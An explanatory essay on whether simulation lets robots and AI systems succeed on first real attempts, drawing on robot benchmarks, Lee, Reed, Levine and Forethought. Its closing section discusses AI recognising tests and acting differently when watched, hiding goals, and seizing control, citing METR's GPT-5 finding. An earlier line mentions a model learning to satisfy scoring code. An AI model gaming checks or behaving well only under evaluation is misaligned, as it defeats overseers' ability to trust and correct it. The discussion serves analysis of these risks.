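Better simulation helps only if the model can find a way to do the task. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 16 household tasks, each set up both on a real table and in a simulator. Astra looked at images from three cameras, chose the next movement of two robot arms, and repeated this until it finished or gave up, rather than writing a program in advance. It had no practice at the tasks and kept no notes between trials.

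The researchers matched the simulation closely to the real setup by copying the shapes of the real objects, weighing them, and adjusting the simulated friction until things slid as they did on the table. In both settings, Astra had no measurement of contact force and could set only how far the gripper's fingers closed. The researchers grouped the tasks by the kind of contact they required.

| What the task demands | Tasks | Real successes | Simulated successes |
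|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping in the right place and aligning, such as nesting cups | 5 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 10 of 15 (66.7%) |
| Controlling force in one continuous contact, such as wiping a board | 7 | 10 of 21 (47.6%) | 10 of 21 (47.6%) |
| Controlling force while changing contact, such as unscrewing a cap | 4 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Astra's failures seem to come more from a lack of skill than from a failure of transfer. Both in simulation and on the table, it picked up a hat but could not line up the opening with a branch of the rack. It closed the gripper on a piece of jelly but did not lift it, and it lost its grip on a bottle cap while trying to turn it. If transfer had been the main problem, Astra would have done well in simulation and badly on the table, as the G1 did.

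The close match between simulated and real results is weaker evidence for the simulator's accuracy than it seems. Ten of the 16 tasks had identical results, but in seven of those Astra failed every trial in both simulation and reality. Almost any simulator will match reality on a task the robot cannot do. For example, unscrewing a cap depends on friction in the thread, and if a model never gets the cap turning properly, its trials cannot show whether the simulated thread is realistic.

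Each task also had only three trials per setting. Results from the two settings never differed by more than one success, but with so few trials, a task with a true success rate of 30 percent in reality and 70 percent in simulation would still produce counts within one of each other more than half the time. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the trials were few and describe the match as specific to Astra.

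The scoring also differed slightly. When Astra had to line up a charger with a socket, people judged the real trials by eye, while a program checked the simulated ones against a fixed tolerance. One simulated trial failed because Astra kept making corrections until it ran out of allowed steps.

### Training the model itself in simulation

If the AI model's lack of skill is what limits it, an engineer can train it to control robots before giving it a particular task. Tang, Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3.8-27B, a freely available reasoning model, in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026). As in the tests of Astra, the model receives camera images and the arm's position, reasons in text, and chooses the next position for the gripper. Ordinary control software moves the arm there, and the cycle repeats.

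This method is much closer to training a policy than to rehearsing a program, because reinforcement learning changes the network's weights. Training compares eight attempts from the same starting scene, each scored 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from them, so the team started with tasks the model occasionally completed and added harder ones as it improved. Training used at least 348,000 simulated attempts, compared with a few hundred per task for an agent that rewrites its code.

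In simulation, the reasoning model's success rate on LIBERO, a benchmark of tabletop tasks, rose from 1.6 to 74.4 percent. π0.5, which had learned from demonstrations of the same tasks, reached 96.9 percent. But when the instruction asked for a different task in a familiar scene, π0.5 fell to 0.75 percent and the reasoning model only to 57.4 percent. The team then trained the reasoning model further on two tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark, picking up an object and pushing three blocks into a row. It went on to succeed in 21 of 540 runs across the whole benchmark, and 15 of those successes were on the two tasks it had practised.

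The physical test covered only those two tasks, on a two-armed robot that the model had never controlled. The table compares three stages of training. The simulated columns come from a different robot and different objects, so they are only roughly comparable with the real-robot column.

| Stage | Picking up, simulated | Aligning blocks, simulated | Both tasks, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.7% | 13.0% | 0 of 30 |
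| After LIBERO | 39.9% | 17.0% | 7 of 30 |
| After LIBERO and RoboDojo | 71.2% | 78.8% | 18 of 30 |

The final model picked up the object in 12 of 20 real trials and aligned the blocks in 6 of 10. With so few trials, its true success rate at picking up the object could plausibly be between 42 and 75 percent. Still, each stage of simulated practice improved real performance, without any data from a real robot.

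The model could make up to 25 movements in each trial, so it had many chances to correct itself. Half of its 12 failures came from running out of movements. In others, it made a mistake it could not repair. For example, a tennis ball rolled away, and the model knocked over an air pump in both of its attempts.

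## Could an AI rehearse an action and succeed the first time?

Some people who expect AI to become far more capable than humans also expect it to master real-world problems by practising them in simulation. If they are right, such an AI might rehearse an action that nobody has performed, such as launching a new kind of rocket, and succeed on the first real attempt. The argument that it could has four premises:

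1. The AI can build an accurate enough simulator without trying the action.
2. Robust planning, or correction along the way, covers the remaining error.
3. The AI can tell beforehand whether its rehearsal is trustworthy.
4. The action resembles the robot tasks on record, so their results are evidence about it.

The premises can partly make up for one another. A gripper that corrects a slip doesn't need an exact friction value, so the better a machine corrects its errors, the less accurate its simulator has to be. An AI that could not judge its own rehearsals might still succeed, but nobody would have good reason to rely on it.

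### Building the simulator without trying the action

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* that building an accurate simulator takes a great deal of real data. He was answering a reader who compared physics to the rules of chess and thought that an AI could learn to act in the world by practising against simulated physics, as DeepMind's AI program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Lee replies that a program that wins on a digital board has won a real game of chess, whereas launching a simulated rocket is a different problem from launching a real one, and probably a much easier one.

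Timothy Lee's main example is the driverless car company Waymo. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Waymo used the real miles to check and improve the simulator. When Lee wrote, its cars crashed much less often than human drivers, but had trouble following directions from police officers and did not yet carry passengers on freeways. To simulate an officer directing traffic, Waymo would have to simulate the officer's decisions as well as arm movements.

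He then imagines China using an AI to plan an invasion of Taiwan. The AI would need to know how many troops Taiwan has and where they are, which weapons its allies have kept secret, and whether the American public would support intervention. It could not work out these facts from general principles, and China could not stage practice invasions to collect data. Even a rocket, which involves no enemy, contains too many atoms to simulate one by one, so an engineer has to choose what to leave out. Choosing well requires knowing how rockets fail. An engineer who knows that fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course can design the tank to prevent it, while one who doesn't will probably leave the sloshing out of the simulator too. The loss of Ariane 5 is an example, since the simulations before launch used stand-ins for the computers that failed.

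Timothy Lee makes a good case that simulators need real data, but the premise requires only that the data come from somewhere other than the action itself. Robotics has several examples of this. ANYmal's team learned how the robot's motors behave from less than four minutes of moving its feet, and Ingenuity's engineers tested its flight in a vacuum chamber on Earth. In the invasion example, spies could count troops beforehand, but they could not observe how those troops would fight or how allies would respond, because neither happens until an invasion begins. The premise is weakest for actions like this, which create the conditions that decide their outcome.

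In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, accepts that today's training methods need huge amounts of data. But it expects AI systems to take over AI research and invent methods that learn a job from as few examples as a person needs, or fewer. Collecting the examples could then be quick. If 1,000 people in a given job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years' worth of experience.

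Forethought also answers the objection that a method invented on virtual tasks might fail on real ones. It separates the trained network from the *learning algorithm*, the procedure that trains it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same learning algorithm worked for both games in AlphaZero. The Transformer, a network design first developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savanna, but people now use it to do string theory. Forethought therefore suggests developing learning algorithms on some digital tasks, testing them on very different digital tasks and a few real ones, and keeping those that carry over.

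Robotics gives this answer some support. The same method, domain randomization, has worked for a drone, a robot hand and a robot arm, although a policy trained for one could not run the others. But engineers chose the ranges to suit each machine, sometimes after watching it fail. Forethought's answer is also mostly about how fast an AI could learn a job once it has real data. Forethought accepts that the AI would still need some, and is unsure whether networks trained from scratch will ever learn as efficiently as people do. Even a person who picks up a job after a month of watching a colleague may botch the first day alone. On a first attempt, a better learner has to get its advantage from other experience. Even a fast learner would need to give a carton a harmless tug, perhaps only one, to work out its friction.

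Tom Reed doubts that enough of this other experience exists. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that for most tasks the available text describes the work without recording the steps of doing it. For example, an AI model can write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion and still play it poorly. Being ten or a hundred times better at learning from data doesn't help if there is no relevant data. Reed makes an exception for computer programming, because the text programmers write is the work itself.

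Physical work has a similar shortage. The RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory, points out that internet images and video teach a model to recognise objects, but that there isn't enough force and touch data for training. A simulator can sometimes fill in what a recording lacks. *X-Sim*, a training system, starts from videos of people doing a task, which contain no robot commands. It tracks how the objects moved and trains a simulated robot to move them the same way. Across five manipulation tasks, it matched robots trained to imitate demonstrations, with a tenth of the data collection time. The missing forces come from the simulator's physics, which may be wrong. *Scaling Robot Data Without Dynamics Simulation or Robot Hardware* (2025) notes that many common simulators don't conserve energy or momentum.

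### What rehearsal can teach

In an interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sergey Levine, a roboticist who co-founded the company Physical Intelligence, whether future AI systems could build simulations and rehearse skills that no human or AI had practised, such as the work of astronauts on a vast construction project in space. Levine answered that an AI can use experience it creates for itself to rehearse and compare alternatives, but can't learn anything more about the world from it. The information in a traditional simulator comes from the person who wrote the equations, while the information in a learned one comes from recordings.

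Information theory has an exact version of this claim, called the *data processing inequality*. Let W stand for the facts about the world, D for the AI's real data (and anything people have told it), and S for the simulated experience it generates from D. Then

$$I(W;S)\le I(W;D)$$

where I(X;Y) measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Simulated experience therefore contains at most as much information about the world as the data that went into it. If an AI knows only that a carton's friction coefficient is between 0.35 and 0.7, a million simulated lifts will leave the range exactly as wide.

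But the inequality limits only what an AI can find out about the world, and an AI can become much more skilled without finding out anything new. AlphaZero had the complete rules of chess before its first game, and playing against itself made it better than any human player without teaching it anything more about the rules. Similarly, an AI that knows the weight, friction and strength of every object in a room could probably improve greatly by practising in a simulated copy of the room. How much rehearsal helps depends on whether the AI already has the facts that decide the outcome and only has to work out what follows from them.

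In an essay on substitutes for real robot data, Levine argued that simulation and similar sources can supplement real data but not replace it. One of his reasons is that a more capable model is better at telling substitute data from real data, so less of what it learns from the substitute carries over. A reader objected that tennis players develop most of their skill in drills before they play matches against strong opponents. MolmoBot's results give some support to both views, since it learned its movements in simulation but learned to recognise objects from real images.

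Finding out whether a new method works on robots also takes physical tests. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* contrasts robotics with AI research, where an automated researcher can test a change entirely inside a computer. Better AI could suggest good designs for artificial skin or muscles, but somebody would still have to use them heavily for a month to see whether they last. Robots also collect less information per touch than people do. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while the two robot hands in the article's comparison have 17 and 94 sensors.

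A reader of that essay replied that people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, so a superhuman AI should do at least as well without years of research on robot training. This seems plausible for many tasks. The roboticist Eric Jang writes that general AI models such as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 are starting to do robot tasks "quite competently", although Astra failed all 12 real attempts at tasks such as unscrewing a cap. An AI could spend those hours practicing on harmless objects. That would prepare it for a first attempt on a delicate object if the hard part is controlling the arm, but not if the hard part is a property of the delicate object that the harmless ones don't share.

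### Planning around the simulator's errors

No simulator will be exactly right, so a first attempt depends on how well the machine copes with errors. Levine told Patel that robots probably don't need to be extremely precise, because feedback can compensate. The slip-sensing gripper supports his claim, but only for mistakes the machine has time to correct.

A capable planner could choose actions whose results don't depend on what it is unsure of. Suppose an AI has to move a 10 N carton and believes that any friction coefficient between 0.3 and 0.7 is equally likely. It could compare three plans in simulation.

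| Plan | Friction it needs | Chance of holding the carton |
|---|---|---|
| Squeeze with 10 N | At least 0.5 | 50% |
| Squeeze with 14 N | At least 0.36 | 86% |
| Slide a hand underneath and lift | None | 100% |

The AI would choose to lift from underneath, so it would not need to know the friction. Someone who considered only the simulator's accuracy would think the lift much riskier than it is. People do the same when they carry a wet box by its base. A much more intelligent AI could think of more plans, so it would more often find one that doesn't depend on the uncertain quantity. This is probably the best reason to expect it to do better on first attempts than today's robots.

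But the 100 percent covers only friction. If damp has weakened the carton's base, the contents may fall through onto the hand. An AI that varied only friction would choose the plan that fails and expect it to work every time. Searching for a plan that is safe against the listed uncertainties can lead to one that depends on something missing from the list. An AI that knew a lot about cardboard might think of damp and add it. But as Timothy Lee points out about rockets, the failures that destroy a new machine are often those that nobody thought of.

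How much this matters depends on the goal. A reader of his essay remarked that disabling a car is much easier than driving one through traffic. A crude simulator may be good enough when nearly any result counts as success, so an AI trying to cause damage might need less accuracy than one trying to build something.

### Ten steps at 97.5 percent

Longer plans give errors more chances. The ultrasound robot succeeded in 97.5 percent of its real trials, among the best results on record for a policy trained in simulation. If a plan consists of ten independent steps and each succeeds 97.5 percent of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is

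$$0.975^{10}\approx 0.78$$

So a plan made entirely of steps this reliable would fail more than one time in five. The table gives the chance of completing longer plans.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 78% | 8% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Timothy Lee writes that building and launching a rocket involves thousands of steps. To have a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a mistake, a team would have to get each one right 9,999 times out of 10,000. Showing that one step is this reliable by counting clean runs would take about 30,000 runs.

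The steps may not be independent, though. If the only cause of failure is a damp batch of cartons, all ten lifts succeed or fail together, and the chance of ten successes is still 97.5 percent. Dependence can also lower the chance of success, because each step starts where the last one ended, and a cube set down crooked makes the next one harder to stack.

A long plan is much more likely to succeed if the machine can correct its mistakes. Suppose each step works 97.5 percent of the time, and the machine notices every failure and can retry the step once with the same chance of success. Both tries fail about once in 1,600 steps, so a ten-step plan succeeds 99.4 percent of the time. If one failure in five can't be undone, as when a glass breaks, the success rate drops to about 95 percent, and irreversible failures cause most of the plan's remaining failures. An AI planning a long first attempt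 would therefore gain more from replacing the irreversible steps than from making the others more precise. Factories and space agencies already inspect work between stages so that they can correct errors.

This is also why the table is a poor guide to how people do long jobs. A builder makes hundreds of mistakes on a house, fixes nearly all of them, and still finishes it. But a builder can see when a wall is crooked. An AI that can't detect a mistake until several steps later may have to undo all the work in between, and some of it may be impossible to undo.

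### Telling a good rehearsal from a bad one

An AI doesn't need to succeed at everything on the first attempt if it can tell which rehearsals to trust. It could act on those and get more data for the rest. Reed doubts that an AI cut off from the real task could do this. He named his essay after *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. He thinks an AI that improves itself against tests made inside a data centre would get better at the tests but couldn't tell whether it was getting better at the task.

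Reed's evidence comes from programming, the field where Reed expects simulated practice to work best. SWE-bench is a benchmark in which AI models repair real software and automatic graders check each repair. Reed reports that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that the graders accept, so a pass is weak evidence that a repair is good enough to use. The robot benchmarks with faulty success checkers had the same problem.

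There are ways to check a rehearsal that don't use the AI's own tests. One is the replay check in *RESET*, which flagged 13 of the 16 harmful errors in size or position. To see how much such a check is worth, suppose that one rehearsal in five is badly wrong, that the check catches 13 out of 16 of the bad ones, and that it wrongly flags 5 percent of the good ones. Then among the rehearsals that pass,

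$$\frac{0.2\times\frac{3}{16}}{0.2\times\frac{3}{16}+0.8\times 0.95}\approx 0.05$$

or one in twenty, is still bad. That is four times better than having no check. But replaying the recording can't reveal a wrong weight or friction. If half of the bad rehearsals are bad for that reason, the check catches only about 40 percent of them, and 14 percent of the rehearsals that pass are bad.

Testing on real tasks would narrow this further. Forethought expects AI companies to measure directly how well a learning method carries over from digital tasks to real ones, and to keep improving the method until it carries over. An AI working in the real world could also write down a prediction before each ordinary action and compare it with what happened. After a few thousand actions, it would know how often the predictions it made with 95 percent confidence came true. This seems a better answer to Reed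 than any test inside the data centre, though it partly supports his argument that AI systems need to work in the real economy to learn what they are bad at.

A simulator that has predicted ordinary actions well may not predict an unusual one. VLA-Arena, for example, predicted real results well when instructions were reworded but not when images were altered. Somebody has to judge which past predictions resemble the new case, and a simulator's score doesn't help with that.

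An AI that rehearses many plans and picks the best tends to pick one that scores better in simulation than it would in reality, as the engineer with 1,000 equally good policies did. The AI could guard against this by testing its chosen plan in a second simulator, built with a different method and different data. It would have to avoid choosing again each time the second simulator gave a worse result, because after enough rounds the plan would fit the errors of both simulators.

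Patel suggested to Levine that smart people who train in a simulator notice which parts of it resemble real life and learn from those. Levine agreed that pilots do this, because they want to fly an aeroplane, know that passengers will one day depend on their skill, and don't care about being good at the simulator. Someone who plays a flying game to win will learn something else. According to Levine, models trained on data from several sources are more like the player, because nothing in their training marks one task as the real one. He expects models with a good grounding in real data to make better use of simulation.

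Training on text about robots probably teaches a general AI model that a real robot can't slide along a wall. Whether the model would use that knowledge depends on what its training rewarded. The AI model that could read the scoring code for its robot tasks also had the written instructions, but it still learned to satisfy the code.

### Robots, people and software

The robot record would be good evidence about a new action with the same features as the robot tasks. Most of those tasks were short, the machine got feedback many times a second, and someone had data from the same machine or a similar one. Other actions people might want an AI to rehearse differ in most of these ways.

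| | Robot tasks on record | Long plans that involve people | Changes to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Mostly seconds or minutes | Weeks to years | Mostly seconds to hours |
| What the rehearsal leaves out | Some contact physics, wear and delays | What people know, want and will do in response | Live users and connected systems |
| Feedback | Many times a second | Often late and hard to interpret | Quick, if the program keeps logs |
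| Undoing mistakes | Often possible | Often impossible | Often possible from a backup |

Reed argues that when a plan involves other people, some of the necessary data doesn't exist before the action. Nobody has a record of what customers will pay for a new product, because they work it out by buying it or not. His example is Twilight Imperium, a strategy board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his turns alone, and by about the fifth minute the game looks nothing like his plan.

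A better player would presumably plan less and respond more, and the argument depends on this correction. Reed considers a version of this reply in which an AI leaves the data centre with little knowledge but learns at superhuman speed. He doubts that AI researchers could develop such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Forethought thinks digital tasks are already varied enough. If a learning method developed on mathematics and programming also worked for a computer game and obscure accounting software, that would be strong evidence that it would work on real jobs.

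Forethought seems to have the stronger case on general skill, but facts about particular people are harder to learn in simulation. An AI could learn to negotiate well by practising with simulated people and still not know the lowest price that a particular seller will accept. It would have to find out during the negotiation, as human negotiators do, while the seller tried to hide it. Loon's balloons also flew through winds that nobody could predict exactly, but a rival who guesses the AI's plan will change their own in response, which the wind doesn't do.

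People may also help an AI get past the hardest physical problems. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will automate physical work later than mental work, because data about physical tasks is expensive to collect and virtual tasks avoid much of the friction of the real world. It describes an early stage in which AI systems direct human workers, who wear cameras and microphones so the AI can advise them as they work. An AI that wanted a carton lifted could then ask a worker, who would deal with the friction. The plan would depend on the worker understanding and agreeing to the request instead of on simulated contact.

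For software, the rehearsal copy can be nearly exact. Suppose an AI has to split the full names in a shop's database into first names and surnames. It can copy the database, run its program on all two million customers, and look for errors. The program will do the same thing to the real database, apart from any customers who signed up in the meantime, so one such rehearsal is better evidence than hundreds of robot trials. This is close to Timothy Lee's description of chess, in which practice and performance are the same activity.

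The copy may still leave out something important. For example, a separate program that sends the shop's invoices might expect full names and stop working an hour later. The rehearsal would have caught this only if the copy had included the invoice program. The simulations before Ariane 5's launch had the same kind of omission. Reed's example of the repairs that maintainers would reject is a different kind of failure, because the code ran correctly in the copy, but the copy didn't show whether the maintainers would accept it.

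So first attempts in software will probably succeed more often than the robot record suggests, and long plans that depend on what people do will probably succeed less often. Many real projects involve both. An AI opening an online shop, for example, can rehearse the code almost perfectly but can barely rehearse how customers will respond.

### Testing an AI before relying on it

People who test an AI system before relying on it face the same kind of gap, because they observe it in artificial settings and have to predict what it will do in real ones. This problem is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They say researchers can test their safety methods only before an AI is able to kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals, but the methods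 have to work afterward, when a failure would leave nobody to try again. They compare this to launching a rocket, which engineers can test in many ways on the ground but can hardly adjust after launch.

An AI might also be able to recognise a test. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to a proposal to release an AI into a series of larger and larger simulations, in the hope that it would never be sure it had reached the real world and would behave well in case its makers were still watching. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI would see through this. They argue that the real world is large enough to contain a believable account of how the AI came to exist, and far more computing power than it takes to run the AI. If the AI made a brilliant stock trade, a billion human trades might follow,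 and testers could hardly fake those. The supplement cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that it was in a test and changed its approach.

The sim-to-real gap is different for an AI that can recognise tests, because the AI could behave well in all of them and badly elsewhere. Even a small remaining difference between a test and real use might be enough for it to tell them apart. In robotics, a carton slips in the same way whether or not anyone is testing the gripper, so a more realistic test is usually a better one.

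Total variation, the measure used in the simulation lemma, limits how much worse an AI can behave in reality than in testing. Suppose that an AI answers single requests, and that the distribution of test requests differs from that of real requests by at most ε in total variation. Then the share of requests on which it behaves badly can be at most ε higher in reality than in testing. With ε = 0.01, an AI that never misbehaves on test requests will misbehave on at most one real request in 100. But a small ε does not make the AI safe if the dangerous requests are rare. If one real request in a million gives the AI a chance to seize control of something important, and the tests contain no such request, ε could be as small as one in a million even if the AI takes every such chance.

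Critics of the book reply that there will be no single moment when testing ends and reality begins, because companies keep releasing AI models, each a little more capable than the last and with a little more responsibility. If models were developing a tendency to deceive people or pursue their own goals, the critics expect that it would cause smaller incidents long before any model could take over the world. Researchers could study those incidents and correct their methods. To avoid detection, an AI would have to hide its goals completely and leave the takeover to a later model, which the critics consider unlikely.

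SimOpt improved its robot arm in a similar way, with real runs after each round of simulated practice, but it relied on the arm's mistakes being visible. Defenders of the book answer that a sufficiently capable AI would have a reason to hide its mistakes, since a small early crime would only alert people. Researchers would then catch and study the AI systems that hide their goals badly, and the lessons might not apply to those that hide them well.

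The critics accept that such AI systems would be among the hardest to study, but still expect to learn something useful from current models. How much they can learn depends on whether AI systems become able to hide a goal gradually, after many clumsy attempts, or soon after their first attempts. If AI research sped up rapidly, the second case would be more dangerous, because there would be little time between the first clumsy attempt and the first successful one.
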